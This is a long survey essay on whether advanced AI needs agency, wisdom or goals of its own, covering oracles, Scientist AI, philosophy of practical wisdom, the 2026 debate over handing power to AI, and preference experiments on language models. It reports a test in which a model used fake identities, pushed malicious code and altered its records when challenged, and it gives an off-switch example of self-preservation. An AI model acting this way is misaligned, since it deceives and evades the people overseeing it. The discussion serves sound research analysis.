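*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) gives a reason to expect any good oracle to be agentic. An oracle counts as agentic if it can break down a goal, ask itself intermediate questions, evaluate partial results, revise its plan and decide when to stop. It can do this without access to the outside world. Solving a hard problem usually takes these steps, unless the oracle has the answer stored. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) denies that an "Oracle of the Library" is intelligent because it generates nothing, but that objection doesn't apply to an oracle that works out its answers.

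### What the dispute over the word leaves open

Part of this disagreement is about what the term "AGI" means. Two people could agree that a machine solves any problem it is given, gives excellent advice about what to aim for, and never starts anything by itself. They might still disagree about whether to call it AGI, and no experiment could settle that. An employer might reserve the term for a machine that can run a department unattended, while a mathematician who only wants proofs might not require that.

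Whether a machine could become that capable without acting is a substantive question. Chai and Railton argue that agency and intelligence evolved together, because an animal that acts finds out where its expectations were wrong. Their machine example is AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it improved as they removed human input. But AlphaZero only chose moves in games that people had chosen, so the example supports the case for learning through action and leaves open whether learning requires a will. A machine could also learn by acting during training and afterwards only answer questions.

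Another substantive question is whether an oracle would stay passive. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, accept that high capability is separable from agency in theory. They add that a question-answering LLM that interacts with a persistent world is already an agent, though its only actions are its words. If such a system aimed to reduce its future prediction errors, it would have an incentive to make the world more predictable. For instance, it could steer users towards questions with predictable answers, without ever starting a conversation. They also expect economic pressure to turn most powerful systems into autonomous agents, since human supervision is slow and expensive.

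### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building something close to the oracle. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its affordances, meaning the range of things it can do. Someone with complete paralysis, for example, may be very intelligent but have no affordances.

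Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. A world model would produce theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. Suppose the data leave two theories of a disease, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If a new drug would work with a probability of 0.9 under the more likely theory and 0.4 under the other, the estimated probability that it works is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.8. The system would not favour a theory because a patient hoped it was true or because a high estimate would please the person asking.

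Bengio and colleagues also try to prevent hidden goals from developing. They would keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the world, so that the system couldn't improve its score by changing what happens. A forecast can still influence events, as when a prediction about an election changes how people vote. They therefore suggest asking what would happen in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or has no effect on anything.

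The proposal is a research plan, so it shows at most that such a machine is conceivable. Its builders would have to make the system explore theories and choose informative experiments, which looks much like agency directed at a problem instead of the world. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can compute which experiment would be most informative without wanting to run it.

They also admit that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action was most likely to achieve a goal, carrying out that action and reporting the result. This resembles the loop in an ordinary harness. If such a small addition can produce a capable agent, most of the intelligence must already have been in the system that answered the questions. This supports the view of Chen's group, but it makes Scientist AI less reassuring as a safety measure, because a user with bad intentions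 could add the loop too.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence. In Fourie's summary, Floridi rejects the standard view that agency requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. A system can be an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, and more sophisticated agents also act autonomously and adapt. On this view, an AI agent that repairs software unaided for a week need not be intelligent.

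Floridi's position can't simply be combined with the oracle argument to show that intelligence and agency are wholly independent, because Chen's group infer intelligence from performance, while Floridi thinks a system can perform well without being intelligent. But both positions count against treating autonomy as a measure of intelligence, and the example of the robot vacuum cleaner is a good reason to agree.

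### Claims that newer agents have overtaken

Several objections from 2025 and early 2026 relied on weaknesses that agents no longer have. Genewein and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes proof and an AI project that translated about 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Given such cases, it is no longer accurate to say that AI in general struggles with long-horizon reasoning. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had also played down AI's early mathematical results, partly because some of the problems were obscure, but that objection does not apply to Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis.

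AI systems have also become less dependent on people to evaluate and correct their work, at least where results can be checked reliably. The same list includes a system that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. No one doubted that the repairs were worth making, so the case provides little evidence about fields where people disagree about what counts as an improvement.

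Roitblat had argued that models could report the solution to an insight problem but couldn't solve one whose answer nobody knew. His example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. They can't, because each domino covers one black and one red square, and the missing corners are the same colour. Someone who sees this doesn't have to try any arrangements. Models could have read the solution to that problem, but Anthropic's AI found surprising steps in the Riemann proof that it couldn't have read about. Although a mathematician set the initial strategy, Roitblat's general claim about insight no longer holds.

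Agents also set working goals that nobody specified. Fourie describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 was pursuing a cybersecurity goal. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities, and tried to get a maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This fits Conner's description rather well, since the model formed new goals in a new situation and adapted them when it met resistance. It isn't evidence of general intelligence by itself, and whether models have lasting goals of their own is a separate question, studied in other experiments.

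Chen's group conceded that LLMs don't form independent goals. That claim is therefore out of date if it includes working goals, but it is still largely true of the goals that start the work. In a paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton still wrote that people specify most of the goals of AI systems, while the systems are free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. For example, somebody else usually decides that half a million lines of code need translating, and an agent may then spend a week deciding how to do it.

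## The view that intelligence without wise judgement is incomplete

Some thinkers consider a mind's intelligence incomplete if it can solve every problem it receives but can't judge which ones are worth solving. For example, an AI agent might translate half a million lines of code without error but fail to recognize that nobody needed the translation. The idea is much older than computers, and the people who hold it disagree about whether good judgement is simply a further skill or also requires good values.

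### Aristotle on cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (c. 350 BC) distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to hit whatever target people set themselves. It deserves praise if the target is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the target is bad. For Aristotle, an embezzler who plans every step correctly and gets the money he wanted still hasn't deliberated well, because he has worked out how to get himself something bad.

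Practical wisdom includes cleverness but also requires the right goal. In Aristotle's account, virtue of character sets the goal and practical wisdom finds the means. But he thought nobody could have practical wisdom without virtue, because all planning starts from some view of what is best, and wickedness distorts that view, as it did for the embezzler. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about something close to cleverness, so it could be true even if Aristotle was right about practical wisdom.

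Aristotle also argued that practical wisdom is not a skill, because people can misuse a skill without losing it, but deliberately acting badly counts against someone's wisdom. For example, a violinist who plays out of tune on purpose, to make an audience laugh, is a better musician than one who can't help it. But a father who gives his son bad advice on purpose is probably a worse father than one who does it by accident, and he is no wiser.

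This is stricter than calling wisdom good judgement. Aristotle called sound judgement about practical matters "understanding", and distinguished it from practical wisdom, which commands what to do rather than only judging it. An oracle that told a flooded town what to aim for but didn't care whether the town survived would have understanding at most.

Aristotle observed that young people can become excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because wisdom depends on particular cases, which people learn from experience. In his example, someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not that chicken is light, can't use that knowledge to improve anyone's health. The system behind the text box resembles the young mathematician, since it can prove a theorem but can't pick a problem worth ten years of work. An LLM's training text describes far more lives than anyone could live, so a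 shortage of cases can't fully explain this. But he also said that young people can use the right words without conviction when they talk about things they haven't experienced, and a model trained on text might do the same.

### Weizenbaum on calculation and Smith on reckoning

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum applied a similar contrast to machines. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's first interview with a patient. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) explains that Weizenbaum chose a style of therapy in which the patient does most of the talking, so that the program needed no knowledge of the world. If a patient mentioned her mother, ELIZA could ask about her family with no information about what a mother is. Weizenbaum was astounded when people hailed the program as the beginning of automated psychotherapy.

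He responded in 1976 with the book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Just Tech's summary of the same name describes the book's distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computation that could ultimately be programmed, while choosing depends on judgement, which can include emotions and other factors that aren't numerical. For example, once a hospital has a points formula, a computer can decide which of forty patients gets the next kidney, but a person still has to choose whether old age should lower a patient's score.

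Weizenbaum thought computers lacked this kind of judgement because they work by formal rules, which leave out the human concerns that come from having a body and a history. Angus illustrates the limits of formal rules with apples and oranges. Arithmetic can add them once someone has decided to count them all as fruit, but it can't determine whether that is a sensible way to count them. Counting them together makes sense for someone packing lunches but not for someone making marmalade.

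Weizenbaum argued that, since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" allows for a wise machine later, and this argument would lapse if someone built one. But he also made a stronger claim, which Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes, that however intelligent machines become, some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans". He held this view even though he was willing to regard a computer with a sense of itself as a kind of animal. The stronger claim would still apply to a wise machine.

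Angus objected that Weizenbaum hardly explained what judgement is, except that it isn't calculation. Without an explanation, nobody could tell whether a machine had acquired it. LLMs can also now converse about almost anything, which weakens one part of Weizenbaum's case, the argument that no program could handle everyday language in general because its meaning depends so much on context.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, gave a fuller account of judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smith called what computers do well "reckoning", which includes both arithmetic and the pattern recognition of neural networks. He described judgement as careful thought that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. Computers lack judgement, he argued, because they have no commitment to the world their data describe. They process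 representations, but it doesn't matter to them whether the representations are right.

Suppose a navigation program directs a van down a flooded road. The driver stops because she cares about the road itself and uses the map only as a guide to it. Engineers could add a water sensor so that a driverless van would stop too, but Smith would presumably see this as one more input for reckoning. His kind of judgement is therefore hard to test for, since a sceptic can always explain better behaviour as better reckoning. It is also close to will, because a machine that cared about the truth would have at least one lasting concern of its own.

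Smith did not rule out that a machine might one day have judgement. He was more immediately worried that people would use reckoning systems for work that needs judgement, and would then come to expect nothing better than reckoning from each other.

### Seven ways for a problem to be intractable

Psychologists offer a more testable account. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues describe wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which analytic techniques such as optimisation can't solve. They say textbook problems don't require wisdom, because each has a correct answer and comes with the information needed to find it. The table lists their seven kinds of intractable problem, with an example of each.

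| Kind of problem | Why calculation fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values in conflict have no common scale | A share of an inheritance against a sister's friendship |
| Transformative | The choice changes what the chooser wants | Having a child |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the outcomes or assign them probabilities | The effects of a new technology in fifty years |
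| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start grow into large ones | The weather on a wedding day three months away |
| Nonstationary | The underlying process keeps changing | What voters will care about at the next election |
| Out of distribution | The situation is far outside past experience | Symptoms that a doctor has never seen |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take impossible resources | The perfect first move in chess |

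The mathematician's question about the next decade of her life is intractable in several of these ways. Nobody knows which of the ten problems will prove solvable, ten years on any of them would change her interests, and there is no common measure for comparing a famous result with work she enjoys. A system that gave her a confident ranking would be unwise even if the ranking turned out well. It would be wiser to tell her that its ranking was no better than chance and ask what she hoped to get out of the work.

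The list probably includes problems that people don't need wisdom to solve. Chess programs handle a computationally explosive problem superbly, but few people would call them wise. The everyday meaning of "wisdom" best fits problems in which values conflict or change. Johnson and colleagues partly allow for this, since the kind of metacognition they consider most important to wisdom is meant for messy social problems in which people's standpoints are partly incompatible.

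The paper divides the abilities that make up wisdom into two levels. One level consists of object-level strategies, which produce possible answers to the problem. Many are heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "prioritise family relationships", that use only a few pieces of information. Others are narratives, in which a person builds a causal story about what is going on. For example, one of the paper's characters, a political consultant called Ron, imagines that his candidate has already lost the election and works out what might have caused the loss. Some are formal procedures, such as a doctor's risk score.

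There are too many of these strategies, and they conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are each good advice on some occasions. People therefore need metacognitive strategies to find the information that the object-level strategies require, choose between those strategies when they disagree, and check whether the result makes sense.

### The cardiologist and her junior colleague

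Another of the paper's characters, Daphne, is a world-class cardiologist who doesn't understand her patient's symptoms. She has a risk-scoring algorithm and two rules of thumb, "trust your judgement" and "trust knowledgeable experts". Normally the two rules agree, because she is the expert. In this case a junior colleague knows the patient's history better than she does, so the two rules conflict.

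Daphne first recognises that her usual methods don't suit this patient, which Johnson and colleagues call intellectual humility. She asks her colleague for his view (perspective seeking), which gives her the information she lacked. She then considers whether something unusual about the patient makes his knowledge less relevant than it seems (context adaptability). Finally, she adopts his view (epistemic deference), which settles the conflict between her two rules. She would still need to monitor the outcome, and start again if his explanation implied that the patient should have died a week ago.

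The scheme includes two more strategies that Daphne doesn't use. Scenario flexibility means considering different ways events could unfold, as Ron does. Viewpoint balancing means recognising and reconciling different people's interests. Willa, the third character, does this when she persuades her children, who are quarrelling about money, to compromise for the sake of their relationship.

Daphne is wise because she can tell when to defer. A cardiologist who deferred to every junior colleague would do as badly as one who never listened to any. The metacognitive strategies can also conflict, for example when there are more colleagues to consult but the patient can't wait. At some point she has to stop reflecting and act, and she can't learn when from a list of strategies.

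### Sternberg's common good

Daphne's wish for her patient to recover is implicit in her story. The psychologist Robert Sternberg made good aims an explicit part of wisdom in his 1998 balance theory. According to a summary of the theory in a draft of the paper by Johnson and colleagues, wise people use their knowledge and skills to achieve the common good, guided by positive ethical values. They balance their own interests against those of other people and society, and the short term against the long term. They also balance adapting to their surroundings, changing them and leaving for somewhere better.

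On the metacognitive account, Ron reasons wisely because he considers how his candidate might lose. For Sternberg, it also matters what the candidate would do in office, so if Ron is helping a crook into power for the fee, his careful scenarios show only what Aristotle called cleverness.

Neither account requires much will in the machine that gives the advice. A system could balance everyone's interests whenever someone asked it to, without having chosen the common good as its own lasting goal. Aristotle would have found that insufficient, because he thought a person who does just acts is just only if they choose those acts for their own sake.

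### Whether wisdom can serve a bad goal

If wisdom is a kind of metacognition, it looks like one more capability that someone could use for any purpose. A cardiologist who wanted to murder her patient undetected would have good reason to recognise gaps in her knowledge, ask a colleague about the patient's history, and consider what made this case unusual. She could follow most of Daphne's steps unchanged. A definition of AGI that included such metacognition would require a more capable machine, but not one that was safer to put in charge.

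Johnson and colleagues accept that metacognition "does not exhaust" wisdom, and that most psychological models of wisdom also include concern for others. They suggest that even a selfish person may often do best by putting the common good first. Someone who deals with the same partners repeatedly, or whose reputation matters to others, usually does better by cooperating. This is a good argument about shopkeepers in a small town, but it is less reassuring about an AI system that could act under many names or had become too powerful for anyone to punish.

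Johnson and colleagues also point to evidence that people with wise metacognition are more oriented towards the common good. But, as with skill at arithmetic, a correlation in people may not hold in machines. People learn to consider other viewpoints while growing up among family and friends whom they care about. A developer could train a model to predict other people's viewpoints without making it care about them. Johnson and colleagues list the possible misuse of wise AI as an open question, along with whether wiser AI would make misuse better or worse.

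### Ethics in a measure of ability

Sternberg's account rules out the murderous cardiologist, but it causes problems when used to define AGI. Suppose two machines have the same abilities, but one serves the common good and the other serves a dictator. If AGI requires wisdom in Sternberg's sense, only the first machine qualifies. A law that used this definition to regulate AGI would exempt the dictator's machine, which most needs regulating. Regulators would also have to decide what the common good is before they could test for it, and two countries might disagree about whether the same machine was an AGI.

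Johnson and colleagues discuss AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, rather than the definition of AGI, but they run into the same difficulty. People have different goals and values, and today's values may be mistaken. Training AI to follow today's values could make it harder for later generations to improve on them. Johnson and colleagues propose giving AI the right strategies instead of the right values, and relying on institutions such as governments and markets to channel conflicting interests, as they already do for people.

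Johnson and colleagues suggest a bias towards inaction, under which an AI would not take an action that risked harm according to any one of several conflicting human norms. This rule still depends on values, because someone has to choose which norms to include, and doing nothing can also hurt people. For example, a hospital that never acted while any tradition objected would have to refuse blood transfusions. Johnson and colleagues expect metacognition to keep the bias in check, but deciding when to override an objection is an ethical judgement. Their proposal therefore keeps some ethics in wisdom, although it requires much less agreement than a full list of correct values would.

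Critics might also worry that a machine's wisdom could differ from the human kind in ways that harm people. Human metacognition developed largely to save scarce mental effort, and a machine with more computing power might reason very differently. Johnson and colleagues think it could also reason similarly, because computing costs money too and rules of thumb help any reasoner that lacks information. They concede that trying to build wise AI would be riskier than halting AI progress, but think it is clearly preferable to advancing capabilities at full speed without wisdom.

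They add that, in the medium term, AI will remain a collaborative tool and won't act autonomously. That prediction was doubtful even when the paper appeared, and the Navier–Stokes proof has made it harder to defend.

### How to train and test for wisdom

Standard training usually rewards a model for its output and not for the reasoning behind it. Johnson and colleagues point out that a model trained this way could copy a wise person's decisions without being metacognitively wise. They suggest giving a model a case, asking for both a strategy and an answer, and rewarding it only if both are right. In Daphne's case, a model would get no reward for prescribing the right drug by relying on its own expertise, or for consulting the colleague and then misreading the history. Alternatively, developers could first train a model to recognise when a situation calls for humility, and then to act humbly.

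A model rewarded for the strategy it states may learn to write down an approved strategy that it didn't use. Johnson and colleagues themselves cite evidence that models invent explanations of their reasoning. They also consider that training may not be enough, because an LLM produces one word or part of a word at a time, with no feedback from its later layers to its earlier ones, and this design may not suit reflection. One possible remedy is built-in checkpoints that stop the model when its confidence falls below a set level and make it try again or seek outside verification.

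Wise judgement is also hard to test. Most tests of metacognition in AI measure calibration, which is how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each, about 80 will be right. This works for factual questions, but not for questions like whether an old man should leave his home, which have no answer key.

Johnson and colleagues would begin with tests psychologists use on people. The examiner describes a social dilemma in detail and asks what should happen next. Experts then score the reasoning against criteria fixed in advance. Models would get new versions of the dilemmas, since the originals may be in their training data. Some cases should involve choices an AI agent might face, such as whether to carry out a debatably unethical request.

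Scoring the reasoning as well as the result agrees with Aristotle, who denied that someone deliberates well if they reach the right act through false reasoning. But experts who score written reflections are judging words, and a system may write more wisely than it acts. Johnson and colleagues agree that nothing can substitute for real-world experience and conclude that people should introduce such systems slowly. They also ask how people would recognise a machine wiser than themselves, since its best judgements might look like mistakes.

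### The dispute of November 2026

Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom* quotes the psychologist Sam Johnson, one of the lead researchers, who compares AI to a child genius. He says that if the smartest person in the world were a toddler, people still wouldn't hand over the nuclear codes. This is a good argument against giving power to an unwise machine. But it doesn't show that intelligence without wisdom is incomplete as intelligence, because the toddler in the example is already the smartest person in the world.

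In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about how much power to hand over to AI. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some people at Anthropic expect humanity to pass authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. According to the article, supporters of this view reason that if AI has proved better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, to keep it from taking charge. They compare this to self-driving cars, since people should presumably drive much less once those cars are proven statistically safer.

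Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, objected, writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also objected, saying he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, he said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control and voice was a terrible sales pitch.

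Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks, including one from February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Mills adds that Amodei had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

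The argument from self-driving cars works because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, and deaths can be counted. A safe driving record is evidence of skill, but it is little help in judging whether a machine should decide how much of a city to give over to traffic. That decision involves weighing quiet streets against quick journeys, which have no common scale, and Weizenbaum would have called it a choice rather than a calculation.

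Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task doesn't quite separate the cases that need wisdom from those that don't. Someone who designs a cancer drug may have to weigh three extra months of life against constant nausea. Writing software can also require wisdom when the software is the next generation of AI. Amodei said he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models without meaningful human supervision.

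His main objection to government by AI would apply even if the AI were wise. He compared it to autocracy, whose supporters have always argued that it makes better and faster decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Weizenbaum similarly claimed that some thinking should be left to people however good machines become. Anyone who accepts this view will want people to keep governing even if a machine passes every test of wisdom, so including wisdom in the definition of AGI wouldn't settle who should govern.

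People may also give up control to machines without thinking them wise. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that its adherents feel that this is inevitable, but don't necessarily think it good. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest money better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, competition gives them a strong reason to step aside. This would require fast and capable systems, but their owners could hand over control without asking whether the systems were wise.

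Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements but doubted that any AI company knows how to avoid a handover. He argues that the companies talk about democratic control and hope that people, helped by wiser AI, will work out the details later. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

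## Does greater capability bring goals of its own?

Some researchers worry that AI systems could acquire goals that nobody gave them simply by becoming more capable, and could then gain power without anyone deciding to hand it over. People who debate whether to hand power to AI assume that humans would make that decision.

Agents already pursue goals that users type in, but people disagree about whether a more capable system will also behave as if it had stable goals that nobody intended. "As if" leaves open whether the system feels anything, and "stable" means that the same aim appears in different situations. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle this question, because it is about which goals a capable mind could have, not whether it will have any. Suppose a firm uses three copies of a model to keep stock records, translate contracts and plan deliveries. The copy that keeps accurate stock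 records is doing what the firm asked. But if all three copies kept finding reasons to rent more computing power, though nobody had trained or told them to, they would be behaving as if they had a goal of their own.

### Steps that help with almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted". He expected such systems to try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom argued similarly, in what he called the instrumental convergence thesis, that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, because these are useful for achieving nearly any final goal.

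Suppose an agent needs a month to finish a job and has a 90% chance of success if nobody interrupts it. If there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first, its chance of success falls to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Disabling the off switch would raise its chance of success by 18 percentage points, whether the job is curing malaria or counting grains of sand. The gain would be tiny for a job that takes ten seconds, and it would disappear if the agent's goal included letting people switch it off.

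The argument begins with an agent that already has a goal and plans well. It explains why one goal would lead to others, but not where the first one comes from. The later goals also depend on the first, since an agent that no longer wanted to count sand would have no reason to keep the computers it had acquired for counting.

### Success at long tasks as a kind of wanting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that wanting comes with the ability to do difficult things. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, meaning that it reliably steers events towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change.

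An agent whose job is to get a footbridge built might find that the steel supplier goes bankrupt, the council rejects the plans, and a flood washes away the foundations. A fixed list of instructions would fail at the first surprise. An agent that succeeds has to keep finding new ways to get the bridge built, so by this definition it wants the bridge. The definition also covers much simpler things. *The Road to Wanting*, from the same supplement, finds "wantlike" behaviour in amoebas and thermostats, though not in rocks.

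On this definition, it is hard to deny that capable agents want things, but they may want exactly what the user asked for. The same model might have helped just as readily to demolish the bridge. Much of an agent's persistence may also come from its harness, which repeatedly prompts the model for the next step. Capability would bring unintended goals only if the agent kept steering outside the assigned task or steered toward something nobody had chosen.

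### From answering questions to doing the work

Developers have a commercial reason to build agents even if a tool that only answers questions would be safer. An engineer who gets a better turbine design from such a tool still has to order the parts, arrange the tests and report the results. A competitor whose agent does all this can sell the turbine sooner. Customers will pay more for finished work than for advice, so developers have an incentive to reward models for completing long jobs despite setbacks.

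Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, note that more goal-directed models can probably form more autonomous agents, and that developers already have plenty of incentives to train for this. The argument is convincing about where the industry is heading, but it attributes goal-seeking to what developers choose to build and sell, and does not show that capability alone produces it. Any unintended goal-seeking would be a side effect of training. For example, an agent might learn to persist so well that it continues when its owner would rather it stopped.

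### Leaving goals out

Others argue that goals come from training choices, so developers can leave them out. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out that before reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, an LLM is a dynamical system but not an optimiser. A dynamical system moves from one state to the next by some rule, as the weather does, and an optimiser is a dynamical system that moves so as to make some quantity as large or small as possible. Hägele and colleagues expect that turning an AI into an optimiser of a fixed quantity would take considerable effort, because such optimisers are extremely rare among all possible dynamical systems.

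The rarity of systems with goals among all possible systems is only weak evidence that training won't produce them, because systems that play good chess are also vanishingly rare and training still finds them. Companies are also working hard to build agents that finish long jobs. Developers choose what to reward, which is a better reason to think they could leave goals out. The oracle argument and the Scientist AI proposal describe systems that would give excellent answers without pursuing anything in the world. But nobody has shown that such a system could match the best agents on the hardest problems.

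Both sides can therefore agree that some kinds of training produce goals. They disagree about whether developers can build very capable systems without that training.

### Whether preferences grow more coherent

In the best-known experiment on this question, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 LLMs two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, swapping the order to allow for models that favour whichever option comes first.

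They then tried to explain each model's choices with a single scale of value, or utility. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², because the same model may answer differently on different occasions. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the parrot has an average of 2, the property law has an average of 1, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the parrot 84% of the time.

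This scale fitted larger models' choices better. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

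Some of the preferences were surely unintended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But a preference is not necessarily a goal, because a person can prefer Bach to Mozart without ever going to a concert. The models only chose between outcomes that the researchers had written, and didn't have to act on their choices.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 newer models choose between tasks and then start work on the ones they chose. In one experiment, a model might choose between converting 40 temperatures and converting 80. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task than of a creative one, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly all the models also preferred questions modelled on what AI models write when left free to questions that real people had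 asked. Developers have little reason to train a dislike of tedious work, so the result on tedious tasks is some of the better evidence for unintended preferences. But Wang and colleagues couldn't tell where the preferences came from, because they didn't have access to the models before their later training.

They also found fewer cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles in choices among questions. This weakened only slightly, to −0.60, when they left out models that strongly tended to choose by position. For choices among occupational tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was a weak −0.25, which could easily have been due to chance. Other results on economic choices are closer to those of Mazeika and colleagues. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) report transitivity scores (where 1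 means no cycles) from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to 1.000 for OpenAI's leading models.

Models' preferences look less consistent on a harder test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each better than the last, such as a series running from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They had the model choose between each of these statements and 30 unrelated ones, and checked whether it chose the ladder's statement at least as often after each improvement. On average, 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time. The table gives the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

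| GPT-5.4 version | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest version did worse than Mini in both columns. The test is strict, since even a drop in win rate from 50% to 48% on one rung means the whole ladder fails. Even so, the results make it doubtful that coherence simply grows with scale.

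Some of the inconsistency may be structured. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models whom a runaway car should sacrifice. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. The researchers found that random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain such patterns. A mixture of several consistent rankings often explained them better, as if a different committee member answered each time. But OLMo 3 7B seemed to have almost five rankings of American cities by population, a question with one right answer. Several rankings can therefore reflect confused knowledge as well as competing values.

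The most direct test of whether these preferences motivate anything found no effect. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, with fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which included essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low in that model's preferences.

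Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models how important it was to do well raised the equivalent figure to 76.8%, so they had been capable of better work. Their work also got worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the promised outcome. The experiment doesn't prove that the preferences have no influence anywhere, since a conscientious translator might also do equally good work whichever charity benefits. But it is a strong reason not to treat a coherent ranking as evidence of a drive to bring about the top-ranked outcome.

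### Whether models use the abilities they have

An agent might fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one. Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the use of available resources and capabilities towards a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, a model that made full use of its measuring ability would reach 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A less capable model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

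The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Averaging four measurements of an 8 cm block would cut the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.4 cm. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well each model measured when that was its only task, then simulated how tall its towers should be. Other tasks involved planning two towers of equal height and building them despite distractions.

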